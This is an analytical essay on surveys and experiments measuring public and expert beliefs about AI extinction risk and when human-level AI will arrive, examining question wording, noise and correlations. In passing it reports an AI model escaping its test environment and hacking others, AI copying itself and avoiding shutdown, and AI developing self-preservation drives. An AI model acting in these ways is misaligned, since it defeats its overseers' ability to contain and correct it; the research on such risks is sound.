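| Rethink Priorities | Published 2024 | British public | Likely causes of extinction, in people's own words | 9% named AI |
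| CBS News | September 2026 | US adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% could give all of these answers without changing her mind. She could tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned and Politico that she sees a moderate risk. She would tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely, and she would leave AI off YouGov's list if she thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were all more dangerous.

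### "Could", "likely" and "concerned"

Pollsters get the highest figures when they ask whether AI *could* threaten humanity, because even a very small probability justifies a yes. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 76% agreed that it could. The Argument asked voters what was likely, but the headline on Jain's article describes what they think could happen. Presumably many more than 25% of voters think AI could end humanity.

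Politico's poll let people grade the risk. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports in *ABD'lilerin çoğunluğu yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* that 17% called it almost certain, 20% called it seriously high and a third called it moderate. These figures add up to about 70%, but the agency also gives 70% for people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% for Trump voters, which fits a total of 63% better, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Either total is a majority only because it includes the people who said "moderate". The title of Landymore's (2026) article on the same poll, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, therefore overstates the result, since calling a risk moderate is much weaker than being terrified of it.

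Yahoo News and The Argument both asked what was likely, but their results differ by 26 points. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", because it might also describe a collapse of civilisation that millions survived. The Argument also surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, and the polls were seven months apart.

People can think extinction is likely without worrying about it, and the reverse also happens. In YouGov's follow-up poll of April 2023, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some believers may not find a divine ending worrying, or may think nobody can prevent it.

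Deadlines lower the figures, as Rethink Priorities found when it asked about 10 and 50 years. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports a survey of 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk about extinction from any cause. The median estimate of the risk was 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500. If the yearly risk were constant, 1% over 50 years would become only 2% over 100 and about 10% over 500. Respondents either expected the world to become more dangerous or gave higher answers for longer periods without doing the arithmetic.

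### One threat or a list

When YouGov asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of extinction in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid. AI came fifth with 16%. In the Western countries where YouGov asked this, between 9% and 16% chose AI.

A list measures how AI compares with other threats, so someone who thinks AI is quite likely to kill everyone may still leave it out. But the limit on how many causes people could choose doesn't fully explain the low figure. The percentages on YouGov's American list add up to 208, and 10% of respondents said they didn't know, so the other 90% chose about 2.3 causes each on average. At least 31 in every 100 respondents could therefore have chosen another cause, and at most 16 of them had already chosen AI, so at least 15% of the sample could have added AI and didn't.

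The list also changes which party looks more afraid of AI. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose AI (18% against 12%), probably because Democrats were more likely to choose climate change (56% against 12%) and a pandemic (35% against 19%). Republicans were also more likely to choose AI in Rethink Priorities' single-choice question of 2023. Opinions about climate change would distort a test for bundling that used this list, because a Democrat and a Republican with the same expectations and fears about AI could answer differently.

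Open questions don't offer a list, so people must think of AI themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, asks for three events that could cause extinction within 100 years and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers. Its latest figure for Americans is 24%, well above Rethink Priorities' 9% for Britain. The Observatory recruited about 300 people on Prolific, whose users spend a lot of time online, and it required three answers. Both choices make people more likely to mention AI. People who don't mention AI may still agree, if asked, that it could cause extinction, so neither figure measures how many people believe that.

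### "Not sure" and the news of September

In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18% of respondents answered "not sure" to the extinction question. Excluding them would raise the share concerned from 45% to about 54%. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, so most of those who were undecided probably picked a side. Even if everyone who was unsure in YouGov's poll had been concerned, the total would have been 63%, ten points below Quinnipiac's.

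The September polls also followed a run of alarming news. Quinnipiac introduced its results by citing recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which are AI systems that act without human permission. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) notes that Politico's poll came after warnings from industry figures. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulators could catch up, and that President Trump rejected the idea because China might gain an advantage.

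YouGov asked its usual question again in September, after the same news, and found 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned. Unless moderates were more worried than liberals, the national figure was at most 61%, so at least 12 points of the gap between it and Quinnipiac's 73% must come from something other than the news, such as wording, the missing "not sure" answers or the samples. Quinnipiac's own trend also suggests that the news had a limited effect. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The news may well have made people more afraid of extinction in particular, but comparing Quinnipiac's September poll with YouGov's April poll would greatly exaggerate the rise.

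Quinnipiac's respondents may also have had different dangers in mind. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus can be concerned about human survival without expecting AI to surpass people.

### "A technology" and AI

In early March 2026, YouGov found 41% of respondents concerned that "a technology" would end humanity, and a month later it found 45% concerned that AI would. Because AI is a technology, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. Sampling error could explain the discrepancy, since the four-point gap is within the margin of error for the difference, about 4.8 points.

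Equal figures would still be odd, because they would mean that hardly anyone feared a technology other than AI. Nuclear weapons are a technology, and in April 2023, 66% of Americans were concerned that they would end humanity. That share seems unlikely to have fallen by 25 points in three years. More likely, many people who read "a technology" thought of phones and social media, which the same survey covered at length, rather than nuclear weapons.

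YouGov's follow-up poll of 2023 contains a clearer case, because the same people answered all the questions. 43% were concerned about the end of humanity in general, but more were concerned about each of five specific causes of it: nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic, climate change and AI. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more likely than a broader one that includes it. Concern isn't a probability, so the answers don't strictly contradict each other, and it would be a mistake to add up or compare the percentages as if they were probabilities. People may find a named danger more frightening because it is easier to picture.

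Replacing "AI" with "a technology" made respondents, if anything, less worried about extinction, but more likely to say that machines would surpass people. In the March survey, 19% said that a technology was already more intelligent than people and 46% that one was likely to become so, a total of 65%. For AI in April, the total was 54%. The 11-point gap is larger than the margin of error. It is logically possible, since AI is one kind of technology, but it is hard to think of a technology that could outthink people and wouldn't count as AI. Some respondents may have had ordinary computers in mind.

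### Do people have a view at all?

One objection to results like these is that most people have no opinion about extinction from AI and make one up when a pollster asks. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*. If so, a correlation between people's answers about extinction and when they expect human-level AI to arrive would mostly reflect how they fill in questionnaires rather than what they believe.

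The Argument's poll offers some support for this. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 27% thought extinction likely. Since 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, about 2% did both. That is a third of the voters who named AI, compared with 27% of everyone else. Because of rounding, the third could be anything from a sixth to a half, so the poll doesn't show that voters who named AI are more likely to expect extinction. Their concern may be mostly about jobs or children. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least persuasive theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most persuasive.

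But voters who ranked the issue low may still take it seriously. They could choose only two issues, so someone worried about rent and healthcare had no choice left for AI. When the research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years, just over a third included AI development, GZERO Media (2026) reports. Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and compares it with abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* showed that ending it was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

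A better test of whether people make up their answers is to ask them again. Made-up answers should change at random, so a person's first answer would barely predict the second. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this with its panel in 2026. Among those with an opinion both times, the correlation between their two answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64. This was nearly as high as the 0.66 for a question about their own behaviour, how often they used AI.

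But Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and opinions about extinction could be much less stable than general views of whether AI will be good or bad. The correlation also leaves out about 150 people who had no opinion in at least one of the surveys, and they are the most likely to have made one up if pressed. Steady national totals don't show that individual opinions are stable, because about half of people would be concerned in every poll even if everyone answered by tossing a coin.

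Another reply is that people in the polls above generally agreed more often that AI *could* threaten humanity than that it is *likely* to end it. They would have no reason to if they hadn't understood the question. People may well work out their answers on the spot, but from things they already believe, such as how much they trust the companies involved. (Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.) Such answers contain real information along with a good deal of noise.

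### How noise hides a link and agreement creates one

Noise makes two beliefs look less closely related than they are. Think of each answer as a person's settled view plus a random error. The *reliability* of a question is the share of the variation in its answers that comes from settled views. A correlation measures how much two answers vary together, divided by how widely each one varies. Random errors don't make the answers vary together, but they do spread them out, so they increase only the number at the bottom of the fraction. This gives:

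observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one question × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between expecting smarter AI and expecting extinction is 0.40, and the two questions have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. A pollster would observe a correlation of 0.40 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.22. If half the public held each view, a correlation of 0.40 would mean that 70% of people who expect smarter AI also expect extinction, compared with 30% of the rest. At 0.22, those shares would be 61% and 39%. Even if the two views were perfectly correlated, the pollster would observe a correlation of only 0.55.

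These reliabilities are plausible. If people's views haven't changed, the correlation between their answers on two occasions estimates a question's reliability. For Annenberg's four AI questions, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.66. The question about support for new data centres nearby scored lowest, but opposition to them rose from 49% to 61% between the surveys, so some of that inconsistency was a real change of mind. Questions about extinction could easily score lower than any of the four. In a poll of 1,000 people, chance alone rarely produces a correlation above 0.06. Noise could therefore hide a true correlation of 0.10, which would appear as about 0.05, but not one of 0.40.

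The choice of question also limits the correlation a pollster can find between yes/no answers. If 54% of people expect smarter AI, the correlation can be at most 0.83 when 45% are concerned about extinction, 0.66 when 73% are concerned, and 0.40 when only 16% choose AI from a list. A weaker correlation found with a different question may therefore reflect the same beliefs.

The formula assumes that a person's errors on the two questions are unrelated, which is false if some people agree with every alarming statement. For example, 20% of respondents might say yes to everything, while among the others, half expect smarter AI and 30% expect extinction, with no connection between the two. In the whole sample, 60% would appear to expect smarter AI, 44% to expect extinction, and 32% to expect both. If the answers were unrelated, only 26.4% would appear to expect both, so the correlation is +0.23.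 If only 10% say yes to everything, it is still +0.13.

Some habit of this kind appears in YouGov's 2023 follow-up poll. One in ten respondents was concerned about all nine threats, including mass infertility and alien invasion, and 17% were concerned about none. If concern about each threat had been unrelated to concern about the others, fewer than one in a thousand would have been concerned about all nine, and about three in a thousand about none. Some people are probably anxious by nature, and others calm. Either temperament or careless ticking could make people appear to connect AI's arrival with extinction, so the cause hardly matters for a test of bundling.

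The same doubt applies to the gap in that poll between frequent AI users and people who never use AI. YouGov adds that people who never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other threats, so they may be less concerned about AI partly because they worry less in general.

A correlation of about 0.22 could thus come from a true correlation of 0.40 weakened by noise, or from no true correlation and a fifth of respondents agreeing with everything. A pollster could measure the noise by asking respondents the same questions again a few weeks later. To detect the habit of agreeing, the pollster could reverse some statements, as AIMS did, or ask about a threat unrelated to AI, such as asteroids. If people who expect smarter AI were more concerned about AI but no more concerned about asteroids, a general habit of worrying or agreeing would be a poor explanation for the correlation.

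## Studies that vary or compare arrival dates

If people who expect human-level AI soon turned out to be more afraid of extinction, a pollster still couldn't tell whether expecting it soon caused the fear. People who already find AI frightening may read more about it and come to think it is closer. Alarming news or a general belief that technology changes fast could also produce both views. The pollster can compare people of the same age, education and news habits, but can't adjust for causes that nobody measured.

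Researchers can test whether an earlier arrival date makes people more afraid by randomly assigning them to read one of two texts that are identical except for the date, then asking everyone how afraid they are. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in temperament, politics and everything else. If the early-date group is clearly more afraid, the earlier date caused the difference.

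### Menon and Zhang's experiment

In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang, who co-wrote the 2018 GovAI survey, ran an experiment of this kind with 2,440 US adults. They measured fear of losing jobs, not fear of extinction. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that "transformative AI" would threaten jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060. In every version, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. A control group received no timeline.

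Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining. Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological account of how distance in time affects judgement. The theory implies that a threat two years away should feel more real than one 36 years away.

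| Outcome | Effect of an earlier date | Effect of reading any of the three texts |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about job loss | No general increase | Modest increase |
| Expected date of job loss | Little change | Somewhat earlier |
| Support for the policies | No general increase | No change |

UC Merced's press release is inconsistent about worry. It describes people as slightly more anxious when the timeline was shorter, but also reports that only the 2060 text raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang's own abstract, which UC Merced reprinted, is more reliable. They write that shorter timelines generally "did not increase concerns about job loss".

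The release describes the overall rise in worry as modest but gives no figure. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people, and the difference between two groups on a yes/no question would have a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. The 2026 text could therefore have increased the share of worried people by a few percentage points more than the 2060 text without Menon and Zhang detecting the difference. The result for 2060 also doesn't show that distant dates are more frightening than near ones, since the other two texts may have narrowly missed significance.

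A more serious problem is that the texts barely changed people's estimates of when they would lose their jobs. The experiment therefore shows the effect of reading an early date, not of believing one. Even if believing that AI is close made people 20 percentage points more likely to worry, which would be a very large effect, a text that persuaded only 5% of its readers would raise worry by just 1 point (0.05 × 20). Detecting a difference that small would take about 19,000 people in each group.

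UC Merced suggests that the dates had little influence because 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Many participants may also have already expected powerful AI soon. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, the median estimate was that human-level AI would arrive in five years. People with that view would not be surprised by 2030, and 2060 would be later than they expected. If early dates caused the worry, the 2060 text should have calmed them, but its readers worried more than the control group. The description of teachers and nurses losing their work therefore probably mattered more than the year.

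Focus groups in summer 2026 offer some evidence that people discount forecasts. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the next round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Catastrophic risk then seemed much more plausible to participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the incident. But Engagious didn't assign people to scripts at random, and it also changed other parts of the script.

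In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the Sentience Institute inferred from its own survey that policymakers should expect more support for AI legislation if people expect human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. Menon and Zhang's results count against this inference, since they found no such effect on the policies they tested, which were mostly about jobs. Zhang had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper, *No Rage Against the Machines: Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences* (2022).

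### From job loss to extinction

Moving the threat from 2060 to 2026 hardly affected worry about jobs, and it seems unlikely to affect worry about extinction much either, because dates matter more for jobs than for survival. Someone who was 50 in 2024 will be 86 in 2060 and won't have a job to lose, but would still have reason to fear the death of everyone, including any grandchildren.

On the other hand, people know their own jobs well and may have firm views about whether a machine could do them. Few have thought as much about extinction, so a text might influence their views on it more. A nearer date could also have the unexpected effect of making some readers more inclined to avoid the subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists "mortality avoidance", the tendency to avoid thinking about death, among the barriers to engaging people with extinction.

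The result is less useful for predicting estimates of extinction risk, because those estimates depend partly on how likely people think human-level AI is to arrive. If a text persuades someone that it is twice as likely to arrive by 2050 as they had thought, their estimate of the risk that AI causes extinction by then should roughly double, even if they think AI is no more dangerous than before and feel no more afraid.

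No experiment published since 2025 appears to have varied the arrival dates given to participants and measured their estimates of extinction risk. Researchers have instead varied what participants read about the danger.

### Experiments with headlines and arguments

The largest of these studies shows that reading about extinction affects people's beliefs about it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

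The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which is smaller as a share of the scale and was not significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. These effects are small, and people still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The capability question also combined two things, since participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm.

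A much rougher poll, reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, measured extinction estimates directly. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, then read one of eleven arguments and answered again. In the main round of 500 people, the average estimate rose by only about 1.3%. Estimates rose for 20% of people, fell for 15% and stayed the same for 65%.

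In a small first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the main round, it included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated this the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, so their ratings can't have had much to do with whether an argument supported a risk of extinction.

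An argument about speed, the closest any of these studies came to addressing timing, was among those that raised estimates most. An argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader suggested that the expert-opinion argument may have lowered estimates because it mentioned a figure of 5%, while the median participant's initial estimate was 11%.

Estimates moved much further at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys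 both before and after the event.

In the surveys, people estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This may overstate the change, because the bands are wide and a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole band. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same band.

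| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern among newcomers may not mean that the talk would have a large effect on the general public, most of whom also know little about these arguments, because people who choose to attend a talk about human extinction are unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 attendees in the comparison agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll of July 2023. The comparison also leaves out about half of the 180 people who attended, some of whom may have left because they were unconvinced.

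The study also had no control group. People who had just heard an hour of discussion may have felt they ought to give a higher number, although the survey was anonymous. Soares, whose arguments the study tested, was one of its two authors.

Kestin and Soares did not ask about dates, so their results can't distinguish listeners who came to think superintelligence was closer from those who came to think it was deadlier. Respondents also had to assume that nobody outside the companies would do much, so the time left for governments to act was largely irrelevant to their answers.

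### Early dates for good and bad outcomes in Sweden

A general belief in fast change could explain a link between early dates and fear without either one causing the other. People with this belief should expect AI's benefits early as well as its harms. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked Swedes when they expected each. Of the 4,046 randomly sampled adults invited, 1,026 (25%) responded online or on paper between June and October 2024. The response rate was low, but a random sample is still a better starting point than an opt-in panel.

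Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six outcomes. Those who said yes then chose one of six periods, from less than a year to more than 20 years. The table counts people who said no as "never". The medians, calculated from the published percentages, cover only people who said yes.

| Outcome | Never | Within ten years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 17% | 57% | 6–10 years |
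| Much better living standards | 60% | 20% | About 10 years |
| Major rise in unemployment | 59% | 28% | 6–10 years |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 61% | 28% | 6–10 years |
| AI or robots do all jobs as well as people | 72% | 13% | 11–15 years |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 66% | 10% | About 15 years |

Fors Connolly and his colleagues report in a table that only about a fifth of the Swedes who expected AI to do all jobs thought this would take more than 20 years. The table doesn't support the claim in their abstract that Swedes projected human-level AI "beyond 20 years".

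In the Swedish survey, 72% answered "never", while only 4% of Americans in the AIMS supplement said human-level AI would never exist. Much of the gap probably comes from the question format. The Swedish survey first asked *whether* AI would do all jobs, which made it easy to say no, while AIMS asked directly for the number of years. Swedes may also be more sceptical, and doing every job, including physical work, is a demanding target.

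More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI to do all jobs as well as people (28%), so at least 5% must have expected the first but not the second. These answers can be consistent, because a superintelligence might lack the body that some jobs require. But some people may also have been thinking of dangerous AI in films rather than AI that is very capable at work.

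People who gave early dates for bad outcomes also tended to give early dates for good ones. Correlations between the dates for the two benefits and the three harms (counting uncontrollable superintelligence as a harm) ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 and averaged 0.45. The average was 0.56 between two harms or between the two benefits. A belief in fast change would explain most of this pattern, though the higher figure for outcomes of the same kind suggests that attitudes to AI also had some influence. Habit could explain the pattern too, because every question offered the same six periods and some people may have kept ticking the same one.

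The highest correlation, 0.70, was between the dates people gave for AI doing all jobs and for uncontrollable superintelligence. The American pollsters didn't report this kind of link between when a person expects human-level AI and when they expect a danger. But the correlation concerns when people expect the danger, not how likely they think it is, and it apparently covers only people who expected both. The date for AI doing all jobs had its next highest correlation, 0.57, with the date for better living standards, so people who expected human-level AI early also tended to expect prosperity early.

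Answers about *whether* the outcomes would happen followed a different pattern. Fors Connolly and colleagues used latent class analysis, a method that sorts people into groups with similar sets of answers, and found three groups:

| | Optimists | Ambivalent | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| Expect medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Expect better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
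| Expect a major rise in unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Expect democracy to deteriorate | 14% | 69% | 28% |

Only 11% of the optimists expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65% of the ambivalent group. The ambivalent group expected far more harm overall than the optimists but less improvement in living standards, which suggests that most people didn't differ mainly in how much change they expected. Whether Swedes expected an outcome seems to have depended largely on their attitude to AI, while when they expected it seems to have depended largely on how fast they thought things would change. The researchers left the question about AI doing all jobs out of this analysis, so the results don't show which group was most likely to expect human-level AI.

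People with some post-secondary education had 1.7 times the odds of others of being optimists rather than ambivalent, but education did not predict the dates people gave. Men had 1.5 times the odds of women of being ambivalent rather than optimists, though men and women gave similar dates. People who rated their knowledge of AI highly were less likely to be sceptics. Among those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, people with higher self-rated knowledge expected it slightly later (a correlation of 0.14).

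Among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older people tended to expect it sooner than younger people did (the correlation between age and expected date was −0.19). In Rethink Priorities' American poll, older people were the most doubtful that AI would ever surpass humans. Both findings can be true because the Swedish correlation excludes everyone who answered "never". If many people in an age group think superintelligence will never come and a few think it is almost here, averaging only the dates given by those few would make the group look the most convinced.

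## Whether AI researchers link the two judgments, and how the public compares

Experts who expect powerful AI early don't consistently give much higher estimates of extinction risk than those who expect it later, although prominent people who warn of extinction often expect powerful AI soon.

### Links among researchers and forecasters

The largest survey of AI researchers, in late 2023, asked most of its 2,778 participants both when human-level AI would arrive and whether AI could cause human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still treated it as the latest large survey in early 2026. The survey's paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, presents the two sets of answers separately in its main results. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply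 than human workers. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5% or 10% depending on the wording.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but their extinction estimates barely changed. On the question that asked about "future AI advances", the median was 5% in both years and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. On another question, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%. If researchers thought that an earlier arrival made AI much more dangerous, these figures should have risen, unless something else reassured them, perhaps the serious discussion of regulation that governments began that year. The two surveys drew different samples, so they can't show whether the researchers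 who brought their dates forward became more worried.

A direct correlation is available for a much smaller and less typical group. In February 2026, 59 people with leading roles in work on existential risk estimated when AI could automate over 90% of jobs and how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was by 2100. Their median date was 2033 and their median risk was 25%. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, so people who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 58% of people with earlier-than-median dates would give an above-median risk, compared with 42% of the rest.

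That is a weak link, and with 59 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to −0.48. The link may be stronger among experts in general. Everyone in this group gave a date between 2027 and 2045, which left little variation for a correlation to show up in. Someone who expected such AI only in 2090 would probably not have joined this field without thinking it extremely dangerous, so the group probably lacks people who expect it late and are relaxed about it, and leaving them out hides a link.

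### What forecasters say early arrival would do

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked forecasters directly how much an early arrival would raise the risk. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 when told to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

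The median superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. Call the overall extinction risk *r*. If the risk with AGI by 2070 is 4*r*, then:

*r* = 0.13 × 4*r* + 0.87 × (risk without AGI by 2070)

The risk without it is therefore 0.55*r*, about a seventh of the risk with it. This is only approximate, because medians from a group don't combine exactly, but superforecasters clearly thought the date mattered.

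Experts gave a similar answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Both optimists and pessimists reasoned that fast progress would leave society less time to adapt.

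*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the panel's slow scenario already describes AGI or something close to it. If so, the fivefold difference understates how much the experts think arrival matters, because such AI arrives early in both scenarios.

These answers show that forecasters think an earlier arrival would be more dangerous. But forecasters who expect AI earlier don't necessarily give higher risk estimates, because people disagree far more about the danger than about the date. Using the superforecasters' figures, someone who raised their probability of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 90% would raise their estimate of overall extinction risk less than fourfold, while individual estimates of that risk can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

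For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. "Existential catastrophe" here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
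| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two camps gave almost the same chance of powerful AI arriving this century. Dividing each camp's risk estimate by that chance gives about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned, so nearly all of their disagreement was about what such AI would do. Disagreement about the near future also explained little of the gap. One of the best questions they found that would be settled by 2030 was whether evaluators would discover that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

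The two groups' dates for AI displacing humans were four centuries apart, but that gap is not clear evidence of a strong link between judgments about timing and risk. AI displacing humans is already close to the catastrophe the concerned group feared, so the question partly measures fear as well as timing. The researchers also chose the groups because they disagreed about risk, so the differences between them don't show how strong the link is among experts in general.

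Group and individual patterns also need to be separated in the 2022 tournament. AI specialists gave a median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 of 3%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters. Specialists also gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare AGI to exist by 2030, compared with 1% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The group that expected AGI sooner was also more worried. But its members may have been more pessimistic in general. Longterm Wiki gives the specialists' estimate of extinction from any cause as 6%, against 1% for superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

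### Two camps of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that people could always turn it off and that the risk of catastrophe was exaggerated. The other group saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

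Preferences about timing correlated with these views, and experts who wanted AGI soon tended to think it controllable. But Field asked when people *should* build AGI. A worried expert might want it never and still expect it in 2030, so this correlation isn't evidence that experts link when they expect AGI to how dangerous they think it is. Agreement that AGI "is too far away to be worth worrying about" also correlated highly with other beliefs, but that statement combines timing and worry.

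Field came closest to asking only about arrival with a question on whether existing methods could produce AGI. On a five-point scale, safety researchers agreed more than academics that they could (3.57 against 2.40), and agreed much less that people overstate the catastrophic risks (1.57 against 3.27). This is consistent with researchers linking the two judgments, but all the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, so apparently only seven of them answered. Most came from the fellowship that supported the study. The belief about existing methods also isn't among the five most strongly connected statements, which all concern control, the nature of AI or the seriousness of the risk.

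### Asking experts and the public the same thing

The 2023 survey of researchers and YouGov's April 2026 poll of Americans produced similar figures, but these are not directly comparable because the survey measured probability estimates and the poll measured worry. In the survey, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. In the poll, 45% of Americans were concerned about extinction.

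Estimates given as percentages are easier to compare. In a June 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%. The researchers asked that autumn about the next 100 years gave a median of 5%, although their question covered a longer period and included outcomes short of extinction. The public seems more pessimistic on these figures, but small changes in the question can change such estimates enormously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower after they saw the odds of other rare events.

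Researchers' answers also depend on wording. In 2023, one random group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment, and another estimated the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause either outcome. The second question was narrower, so its estimate should have been lower, but its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. The format also changed the dates, as it had in 2016. Researchers put the 50% point 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 years away when they named the years themselves. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116. A gap of a few decades between the public and researchers therefore means little unless both answered the same question in the same format.

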